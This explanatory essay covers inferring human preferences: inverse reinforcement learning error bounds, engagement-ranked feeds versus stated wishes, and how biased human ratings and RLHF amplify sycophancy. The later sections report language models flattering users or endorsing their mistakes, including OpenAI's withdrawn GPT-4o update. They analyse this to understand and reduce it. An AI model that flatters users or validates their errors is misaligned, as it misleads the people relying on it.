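Their first theorem applies when actions can vary continuously, as a steering angle does. For any assumed model, any recorded set of actions and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person for whom the model stays within that limit in every situation, but the squared error in the inferred parameters exceeds half its largest possible value.

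In one example, a person chooses actions between 0 and 1, and an unknown number, also between 0 and 1, determines which end of the range is better for her. Her true number is close to 0, so she should prefer actions near 0, but she hugely overvalues a tiny interval around 1, the only action in the record. The interval is so narrow that the bias barely changes her overall behaviour. The observer sees the action 1 and infers that her number is close to 1. To produce this error, the bias has to affect exactly the recorded actions and not almost identical ones, and no known human bias does that.

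To exclude such cases, Hong and colleagues assume *strong log-concavity*. This means that if one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter, the curve always bends downwards, by at least some fixed amount c. So as the parameter rises, an action that has started to become less likely cannot become more likely again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this assumption,

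average squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The bound is linear in the squared error, so halving the allowed parameter error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. With c = 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows a parameter error of up to 0.2, and a divergence of 0.005 nats allows one of up to 0.1.

#### How useful the bound is

The value of c can be very small. For noisy rationality with two options, the downward bend equals β² × p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted share of one option. At β = 2 this is 1 for an even split but only 0.01 when the predicted share is 0.25%, as it is for the woman with the evening course. The divergence there was 4.92 nats, so at best the bound limits the squared error to about 1,000. The actual squared error was 4² = 16, so the bound holds but is too loose to be useful. It is weakest for people whose preferences should be clearest.

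The assumption can also fail without a contrived person. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid where moving up is best if the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. As the reward rises, moving up becomes less attractive and then more attractive again.

For myopia, they show that the divergence is at most

2 × number of actions × largest reward × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

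where γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and actual discount factors. This limit falls to zero as the two factors approach each other, but it rises steeply when people look far ahead. With two actions and rewards of at most 1, assuming 0.6 when the truth is 0.5 allows up to 2 nats. Assuming 0.99 when the truth is 0.9 allows up to 360. A similar formula covers people who misjudge how the world responds.

#### Tests with simulated and real people

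Hong and colleagues then used simulations to test how the error grows. Simulated people crossed an eight-by-four grid towards a goal worth 3 units, past lava worth nothing and a nearer stopping place worth 1. On 30% of moves they went in an unintended direction. Some underestimated this risk, and others discounted future rewards too heavily. The observer assumed the people were noisily rational and chose among 64 possible values for the goal, from 1 to 4. In all three layouts, the error in the inferred value rose gradually as the bias grew.

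The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 recorded actions, choosing among 32 candidates. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft, and others had not finished learning the game.

Finally, they recorded ten people playing a simplified version and trained a network to imitate them as a group. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a near-optimal player and gradually mixed in the imitated human behaviour. The inferred position improved as the model became closer to the human one, and small errors in the model never produced terrible estimates.

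This evidence is encouraging, but the test was easy for the observer. Each mixture moved the model directly towards the behaviour that generated the data, while real research on human choice may fix one error and introduce another. Pooling ten players also hides how they differ, and the observer had to infer only one number in every experiment.

### Why the two theories disagree

The number of unknowns explains much of the disagreement. Skalse and Abate let the reward function assign a separate number to every step from one state to another, which leaves room for potential shaping. Shaping changes the reward without changing the probability of any action, so the curve in Hong and colleagues' assumption is flat in that direction and c is zero. Their bound therefore cannot apply to unrestricted reward functions of this kind. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward function fits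 the data best, which *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* criticises as untrue in most real cases.

Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the reward function can remove their counterexamples. If only one step in the environment carries any reward, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policy is best. The example of the second woman at the market requires a pleasure of 90 followed by a misery of 99, which a system could reasonably treat as implausible. But it is hard to choose restrictions that exclude such cases without also excluding a real user's true reward function. A restriction to mild consequences, for example, would fail for someone with an addiction.

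The theories also concern different kinds of assurance. Skalse and Abate analyze the worst case, where a single pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, even if the inference works well for most people. Hong and colleagues' bound concerns the average error, given the person's true reward function. Typical cases matter to a developer who needs to know how often a route planner will infer the wrong preferences, but rare cases also matter for a system that could do serious harm by getting one person's goal wrong.

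Finally, the two sides measure error differently. Squared distance can mislead. If the motorway is better by 1 unit and the system infers 100, the squared distance is enormous, even though the system still identifies the preferred road. It is almost zero if the system infers +0.01 when the truth is −0.01, which reverses the preference. Skalse and Abate's distance treats the first inference as perfect and the second as completely wrong.

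The distance measure can make some failures look worse than their practical effect. At β = 1, a person whose true gap is +0.01 picks the better road 50.25% of the time, and one whose gap is −0.01 picks the same road 49.75% of the time, so a tiny error in the observed shares is enough to mistake one person for the other. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves that no planner whose behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function is robust to every small error in the observed policy, and near-ties like this one are the simplest reason. But either person loses only 0.01 units by taking the wrong road. The paper calls this example "not too concerning", although the theorem also covers reward functions with large values, because shaping can account for nearly all of their size.

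Two studies from 2026 find conditions under which errors stay limited. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* covers systems that learn from comparisons when they can't see the full state. The error caused by inaccurate beliefs about the hidden state scales with the square root of the inaccuracy, so halving that error requires cutting the inaccuracy to a quarter.

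*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a person whose behaviour fits a reward function slightly different from her true one. Apart from the usual error due to limited data, the inferred reward function then works as well in a new environment as the person would. A wrong β fits this description as long as the rewards stay within the allowed size, because it only rescales them. But the same nearby reward function has to explain her behaviour in every environment, and present bias can easily break that condition. For the woman with the evening course, no single value for the videos fits both her same-night and her advance choices.

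## Clicks and viewing time as evidence of what users want

A video service records the videos that the woman with the evening course watches on the night but not the courses she books in advance, so it has only part of the evidence about what she prefers. Such services run *recommender systems*, which choose and order the items each user sees, largely by predicted *engagement*. Engagement is anything a user does with an item, such as clicking on it, replying to it or spending time viewing it. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including whether the user would linger on it for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

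Ranking by engagement infers what users want on a very large scale if the developers take engagement as a sign of value. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes the mismatch between the clicks the system predicts and the preferences its designers hope to learn. Their hope is reasonable if users are noisily rational.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user whose choices can conflict with what they want. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

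In the model, a user with two selves scrolls through items one at a time. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until she no longer wants to be there, and after each item she wants to continue with probability q. For every item she views, she also gives up W, the value of what she could be doing instead. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's *moreishness*, the item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides, and leaves if she has had enough.

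A visit therefore has two phases, the items she wants and the items she scrolls through after she has had enough:

expected number of items = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

expected value of the visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. Like Beth, who avoided the doughnut shop, she foresees what her impulsive self will do, and she stays away if she expects the visit to do her more harm than good.

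Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so she wants five items on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content harder to stop consuming without making it better.

| Moreishness p | Items viewed per visit | Value of the visit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 |

A platform that tracks only the length of this user's visits sees steady improvement until she suddenly quits. Her visits are longest just before she quits, when they are worth nothing to her.

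Visits can also get longer because the user is getting more from them. If the platform had instead kept p at 0 and raised q to 0.875 by making its content interesting for longer, she would again view eight items, but the visit would be worth 8 to her instead of 2. The average length of a visit is the same in both cases, so the platform can't use it to tell which change it has made.

Engagement can mislead even when the user has no impulsive self. With p = 0, v = 1.4 and q = 0.9, she views ten items worth 4 in total, whereas the original five were worth 5. A long series of instructional videos can have this effect when one short video would have been enough. A gap between engagement and value therefore doesn't prove that a user is impulsive. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising value if no content is very moreish and all items are about equally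 valuable.

The model treats the reflective self's judgement as the user's real preference, an assumption that scrolling records cannot confirm. It also does not show how moreish real platforms are.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 US users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The most recent tweets serve as a baseline, because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

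The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users still wanted the algorithm's selection slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform than a chronological feed did. Engagement was thus a weak guide to what users said they wanted in general, and a misleading one for political tweets.

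Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a later study of 715 users of X (formerly Twitter). Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and their colleagues surveyed each user on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and scored the posts in the user's feeds on the same values. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute the mismatch partly to engagement-based ranking, because people engage more with posts they disagree with.

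The two results are compatible, because someone may want to see a post that offends her values, perhaps to know what the other side is saying. The X study also suggests a simpler source of error than weak self-control. Even if a user's angry reply is carefully considered and sincere, the system will be wrong to treat it as a request for more posts like the one that provoked it.

### What an algorithm learns from hurried choices

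Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether an algorithm picks up more prejudice from quick choices than from slow ones. They model clicks with the noisy-rationality formula with β = 1, except that the user acts as if a post from someone outside her own group had only a fraction of its value. If a post is worth 1 to her, she clicks on it 73% of the time when it comes from her own group. If she counts only half the value of an outsider's post, she clicks on an equally good one 62% of the time, and a system that inverts the formula infers that the outsider's post is worth 0.5. Agan and colleagues expected the discount to be larger when people choose quickly.

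In the first experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a set of 42. Each film came with a real review under an invented name that suggested the reviewer's race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so a name carried no information about the film. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes and a clock that counted in minutes. Participants with 15 minutes were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the reviewer seemed to belong to their own group, and those with five minutes were 3.1 points more likely. Both differences are sizable compared with the roughly 18% chance of choosing any other film.

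The researchers then trained one algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. Both algorithms ranked films for the same participants, whose choices the researchers had kept out of the training data. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than other recommendations, and the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

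A second experiment, with 753 white men, fits the theory less well. The men's choices showed no significant favouritism, whether they were in a hurry (0.5 points) or had time to spare (0.8), yet the algorithms ranked own-group films 3.3 places higher in the hurried condition and 1.9 places higher in the other. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which makes a slight tendency easier to detect, and that a small difference in predicted clicks can move a film several places. This explains why the algorithms showed a bias that the choices did not, but not why the bias was larger in the hurried condition, where the men had shown slightly less favouritism.

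#### Two algorithms at Facebook

Agan and colleagues also audited two Facebook algorithms. News Feed orders posts from friends, and People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 people, users reported thinking more carefully about whom to add as a friend than about how to react to a post.

Interviewers recorded the first 60 posts in the News Feeds of 662 US users and asked how much the user wanted to see each post that came from a person. Among posts that users wanted equally, those from friends of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher. A similar audit of 200 users in India compared Hindus and Muslims and found a difference of 1.11 places. Neither audit detected favouritism in People You May Know. The US data rule out an effect above 0.19 places, but the smaller Indian sample rules out only effects above 0.84.

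Users' own ratings hardly differed between groups. For 104 US users, the interviewers also recorded recent activity. Posts from a user's own group made up 45% of the ten posts they most wanted to see, 51% of the first ten that News Feed showed them, and 60% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. Users favoured their own group more in their behaviour than in their stated wishes.

The comparison between the two algorithms is only suggestive, because they differ in more than how carefully people use them. The interviewers also asked users to rate posts by how much they wanted to see them, but suggested friends by how familiar the person was.

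### Feeds that follow stated preferences

If clicks mislead, a platform could rank by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated and keeping the ten rated highest. The resulting feed contained less anger and less partisanship than Twitter's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the user's own side than Twitter's feed did, and about as much towards the other side.

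This is the opposite of what Agan and colleagues found for race and religion, where users' stated wishes favoured their own group less than the ranking did. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be partly deliberate, in which case slowing people down would not remove it. They also tried breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one, which greatly reduced hostility without showing users more of their own side. In both versions they had few tweets to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had already picked about half of them.

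Later projects have tried other ways of asking. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ranks tweets from a user's existing feed according to values, which again limits the choice to tweets the engagement algorithm selected. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed based on an interview about their wishes 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29%, with no preference in the remaining 23%. When participants described their wishes on a structured form instead, the split was 33% to 28%, which is not significant. A platform can therefore gain little from asking users what they want if it asks in the wrong way.

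The benefit of asking users what they want may also shrink with time. *Compass* (2026) tested a video feed that follows users' lists of what they want to see more of and what they want to avoid. This feed matched the list of wanted content from the start and continued to do so. The comparison group's feeds matched it less closely at first but improved during the study.

### Looking good, real enjoyment and revenue

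People may say they want serious news because they want to be the sort of person who reads it. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this problem by asking 20 young adults to design a feed for an invented person. The participants chose more reliable sources than those in an engagement-maximising feed and found the result more satisfying, though they also kept some content because it was entertaining. Choosing for someone else removes one reason to show off, but people may choose more serious news for a stranger than they would want for themselves. The study also cannot show how often people's stated preferences differ from their behaviour, because the researchers excluded four people whose preferences and behaviour matched.

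The Twitter audit gives some reason to believe the survey answers. Users said they preferred tweets from their own side and did not reject hostility towards the other. Someone trying to seem fair-minded would be unlikely to answer this way, though someone trying to seem loyal might.

Agan and colleagues defend their ratings by noting that participants didn't know the study was about race. None of the 50 people asked to guess its purpose mentioned race. They add that a wish to look unprejudiced should also have distorted the answers about suggested friends, where they found no bias. This second argument is weak, because a question about how familiar someone is gives participants little chance to make themselves look good. The first film experiment is better evidence, because it compares hurried choices with unhurried ones and doesn't rely on stated preferences.

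Another objection is that people often value what engages them. The Twitter users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall, and those tweets made them happier as well as angrier. Kleinberg and colleagues allow for this in a version of their model where an item's value rises with its moreishness. If each item's value is 2 + 0.8p, with W and q as before, the visit is worth 5 at p = 0 and 6 at p = 0.5, so a platform that removed everything tempting would leave the user worse off. But the longest visits, of nearly 14 items, occur at p = 0.90, where they are again worth nothing to her.

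Kleinberg and colleagues propose several ways to tell enjoyment from compulsion:

- **Visits.** If a change makes visits longer but fewer people come, the content has probably become more moreish and less valuable.
- **Breaks.** A user who is enjoying herself will carry on after a suggested pause, while one who had already had enough gets a chance to leave.
- **Ratings after a visit.** Once visits are long enough, further length goes with lower value if p is greater than q, and with higher value if q is greater than p.

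Each adds information that the average length of a visit lacks, though someone still has to decide what the new behaviour means.

Platforms may also know what users want and maximise engagement anyway because it brings in advertising revenue. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately exclude this motive by modelling a platform that aims only to improve its users' welfare. The platform still harms them, which proves that mistaken inference is enough to cause the problem, but not that it is the cause on real platforms. The Twitter audit can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a company that misreads its users and a company that exploits them could produce the same ranking.

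The film experiments separate the two explanations most clearly. The researchers' algorithms were trained to predict choices, not to maximise revenue, and the ones trained on hurried choices were still more biased. The Facebook audit supports the same conclusion, since one company ran both algorithms and only News Feed showed the bias. But the two algorithms may contribute to revenue differently, so the profit motive could still explain some of that difference in bias.

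The revenue explanation also assumes that a platform loses money if it stops ranking by engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption indirectly. For six months around the 2024 US election, the researchers used a browser extension to change volunteers' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 volunteers to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, most of which promoted posts likely to reduce political hostility. On average across the alternatives, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. A platform can therefore change its ranking without losing much of its users' time, at least on desktop computers, where the extension worked. However, the alternative feeds did not follow users' stated preferences, and participants reported slightly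 fewer positive experiences.

A more direct test would be whether a platform changes its ranking when its own surveys show that users don't want what they click on. The company would have a reason to change it if it had misread its users, but not if it ranked by engagement for the revenue.

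## Biased ratings and rational-person assumptions in language models

Ratings of a chatbot's answers can mislead about what people want, even though raters are trying to pick the better answer, unlike people clicking through a feed, who usually aren't judging anything. Raters can like an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality, and a reward model learns those reasons along with the good ones. A separate problem arises when a language model has to interpret people's behaviour itself, because it may overestimate how rationally they choose.

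### How a flattering answer gets the higher score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a flawed business plan. One answer explains the flaw and another praises the plan. The accurate answer is worth 1 unit more to the user, but the praise adds 1.5 units of appeal when raters compare the two. Raters therefore act as if the flattering answer were better by 0.5 units, and under the Bradley-Terry formula they prefer it 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) ≈ 62% of the time.

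The reward model is fitted to that percentage, so it scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher, although that answer is worth 1 unit less. Collecting more comparisons makes the wrong estimate more precise but doesn't correct it, as in the example of the evenings of videos.

The same appeal doesn't always change the ranking. If explaining the flaw were worth 3 units more than the praise, the reward model would rank the answers correctly but understate the gap by half. A confident tone, extra length or a persuasive argument for a wrong conclusion would have the same effect as praise if raters favored it more than it deserved.

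### What training does with the score

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training on a biased score produces it. Developers usually train a model to raise its score while limiting how far it moves from the original model. In the ideal case, the result is

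new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(t × score)

where t sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the original model flatters 20% of the time. With a score gap of 0.5, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.5 × t).

| Training pressure t | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 97% |

Raters preferred the flattering answer in only 62% of comparisons, but a model trained hard on their choices gives the flattering answer almost every time. Each flattering answer leaves the user 1 unit worse off, so the average loss rises from 0.2 to 0.97 units.

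A developer can get the same effect without further training by generating several answers and returning the one with the highest score, a method known as *best-of-N*. In this example, the user sees flattery whenever at least one of the N answers is flattering, which happens 59% of the time with four answers and 97% with 16.

Shapira and colleagues prove that light training makes a model agree with users' mistakes more often if answers that agree with a mistake score higher on average than answers that correct it. The size of the increase also depends on the original model. If the model never agrees with mistakes, training has no tendency to amplify.

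Raters can even prefer agreement in most comparisons without agreement getting the higher average score. For example, a language model might give one agreeing answer or any of ten equally likely corrections. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections 60% of the time, but prefer it to the tenth, an unusually clear one, only 1% of the time. In the reward model's units, the agreeing answer scores 0.41 higher than each of the nine and 4.6 lower than the tenth, so the corrections score 0.09 higher on average.

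To find out how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken view to each. They generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-N produced more sycophancy on those questions as N grew, and less on the others.

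Training on ratings can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, likewise stresses that whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the bias in the comparison data. In Shapira and colleagues' test, however, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic across the full set of questions than the version without it.

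Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a user's mistake. In the business-plan example, a penalty of 0.5 would return the rate of flattery to its original 20%. The penalty would not remove the flattery that the model started with, and it requires a reliable way to detect both the mistake and the endorsement. The proof covers the ideal case, and they leave it to future work to test whether the penalty preserves the other benefits of training.

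### How strongly real raters favour agreement

In 2024, Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. A general preference for agreement isn't necessarily a bias, though, because users are often right.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two cases using 41,783 rated examples in which the user had made a claim. A language model judged whether the claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. The examples came from three datasets. In HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, real users voted on answers from competing models. Community Alignment, built to study differences in values, contains ratings from people recruited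 in five countries.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less | Share of wins for the more agreeable answer, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The 59% in the first two datasets is close to the 62% in the business-plan example. But these figures include many users who were right, and agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways. When users made valid factual claims in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 14 to 15 percentage points more often than the rejected answer was. A reward model should learn to favour agreement with such claims.

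For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the same margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. High stakes also had no consistent effect, raising the overall margin in Chatbot Arena from 7.8 to 16.3 points but lowering it in HH-RLHF from 12.5 to 2.9.

These differences are evidence against the idea that raters simply like agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and setting affect what raters reward, since someone voting for a favourite model may judge differently from someone in a study of values. The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions. The automated grader is another source of error, although it matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 test items, and two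 other graders found overall margins in the same direction.

Even if raters favour agreement with users only when the users are right, a reward model could still learn to favour agreement with users who are wrong. If most users in the data are right, agreement correlates with quality, and the reward model may score agreement itself highly.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

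The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Users can rate an answer before they have followed its advice and seen the result, so present bias can affect the rating.

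Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The user trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it favoured the same appealing behaviour that had distorted the training. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and began adding one afterwards.

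This is OpenAI's own early explanation of a release that combined several changes, so it can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The company says ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Later measurements suggest that such personal information does affect sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages from invented users, written to invite undue agreement. Adding the user's profile just before the message raised the rate of undue agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Adding a conversation with a different invented user also raised the rate, while adding a long analytical text slightly lowered it. Some sycophancy therefore depends on what the model reads during use, even when its training stays the same.

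Replacing human raters with a language model can also introduce the bias. In the same study, an automated judge graded answers on values such as empathy and supportiveness, and the researchers trained a small model to score well. The trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the grading instructions emphasised these values than when the instructions downplayed them. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly picked values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

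### Bias, ignorance and disagreement

Raters might prefer the flattering answer 62% of the time for reasons other than bias. The table shows three groups of raters, each of which would produce that figure.

| Cause | What the raters do | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | All of them see the flaw in the plan, but the praise sways them | Asking them to compare the same content without the praise |
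| Ignorance | 58% miss the flaw and judge the flattering answer better by 2 units; the rest see it and judge correctly | Telling them about the flaw |
| Disagreement | 62% want encouragement and always choose it; 38% want criticism and always choose that | Asking the same people several times |

The reward model learns a score gap of 0.5 in every case. If the cause is disagreement, the score correctly identifies the answer the majority wants, but a model trained hard on it would also flatter the 38% who want criticism. Using better-informed raters would address ignorance but not the other two causes.

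Shapira and colleagues' factual questions have correct answers, so a reward model that favours a user's mistake is wrong regardless of its raters' values. Their test can't show whether raters wanted to please the user or shared the user's mistake. They predict that if shared mistakes matter, ratings from people who asked the questions will produce more sycophantic reward models than ratings from independent raters. The large margin for invalid moral and personal claims in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, fits that prediction. But the overall margin was larger in HH-RLHF, and the datasets differ in too many ways for the comparison to test the prediction.

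Bhattacharjee and colleagues can tell justified from unjustified agreement, but not whether a rater knew that a claim was invalid. They also label some claims as contested or based on values, which helps avoid treating a difference in values as an error. But their percentages combine many raters, so they don't show whether individual raters wavered or different raters consistently wanted different things. The thumbs-up ratings in OpenAI's account have the same limitation.

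Horter and colleagues use a well-known puzzle to illustrate how raters can be biased even when they have all the facts they need. The puzzle describes Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. This is a mistake, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

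Horter and colleagues use questions designed to trigger biased judgments and simulate raters who choose the biased answer three times out of four. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the biased answer then scores ln 3 ≈ 1.1 higher than the alternative. The researchers know that bias explains these labels because they simulated the raters, but the experiments can't show how common such bias is among real raters.

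### When the language model interprets people

An assistant that predicts a user's choices or infers her wishes also relies on a theory of how people choose, even if no programmer wrote one down. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) used two psychology experiments to find out what theory language models apply.

#### Predicting choices between gambles

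The first experiment used choices13k, a dataset of people's choices between pairs of gambles. For example, one option might pay $27 for certain, while the other pays $25 with 90% probability and $92 with 10% probability. The second is worth $31.70 on average, so someone who always maximises expected value would take it, but a cautious person might prefer the certain $27.

Liu and colleagues asked five models to predict what participants had chosen in 9,831 of these problems. The table gives the results when the models reasoned step by step before answering. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match.

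| Predictions by | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |

People's own choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the highest expected value. GPT-4o's predictions were therefore much closer to expected-value calculations than to people's choices. Asking the models to choose as if they were participants gave similar results. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had done.

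Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions did not closely match either people's choices or the options with the highest expected value. GPT-4 Turbo's had a correlation of 0.60 with people's choices and 0.41 with the highest-expected-value options. The best explanation for its answers was that it sometimes used the probabilities correctly and sometimes ignored them.

Like loss aversion, caution about risk isn't necessarily a mistake. The experiment shows that the models underestimated how much people's choices depart from expected value, but not how much of the departure they missed reflects bias rather than ordinary caution.

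#### Inferring preferences from choices

The second experiment reversed the task. The models were given a person's choice and judged how strongly it suggested that she liked a particular item. For example, choosing candy X over candies A and B together is stronger evidence of liking X than choosing it over A alone. In the original 2017 study, Jern and colleagues asked people to rank 47 such choices from weakest to strongest evidence. Liu and colleagues had the models compare the choices two at a time and built a ranking from the results.

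People's rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of an observer that assumes noisy rationality and applies Bayes' rule. When GPT-4o used step-by-step reasoning, its rankings had a correlation of 0.95 with the observer's and 0.97 with people's. In a harder version with electric shocks instead of candies, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.87 with people and at most 0.74 with the observer, so where people departed from the rational observer, GPT-4o stayed closer to people.

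People therefore seem to assume that others choose rationally, even though they often don't themselves. The 0.97 figure shows that GPT-4o interprets choices as people do, but not that either interprets them correctly, because the task had no record of what the person choosing valued. If people interpret choices this way, a friend who saw only the evenings the woman spent watching videos could make the same mistake as the recommendation system.

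Shared assumptions would also make the error hard for raters to notice. Liu and colleagues suggest that people find language models' behaviour believable because it matches how they expect others to act. They add that raters comparing a chatbot's answers may judge them by these expectations rather than by how people behave. They did not ask people to predict the same gambles, so they couldn't directly compare the size of the two errors. Earlier research found, though, that people expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than they are themselves.

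### Whether newer models make the same assumption

Liu and colleagues ran their inference tests in the spring of 2024, on models that developers have since replaced. Later evidence comes from a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to come closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two thirds. If the others pick at random, the average is about 50 and the best choice is about 33. If everyone reasons this way and picks 33, the best choice is about 22, and further steps lead towards 0. In a 1995 experiment, nobody chose 0 and only 6% chose a number below 10, so a player who expects perfect reasoning will usually lose.

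In *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025), four of five models from 2024 generally picked lower numbers than people did in the same number-choosing game. The researchers concluded that models tend to see their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models often lost by playing "too smart". The published version included newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

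The models' own reasoning was imperfect. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so choosing 0 can't lose, yet Alekseenko and colleagues found that none of the five models consistently chose it. The researchers also cite another game in which language models reasoned less deeply than people, so models may not overestimate their opponents in every kind of strategic problem.

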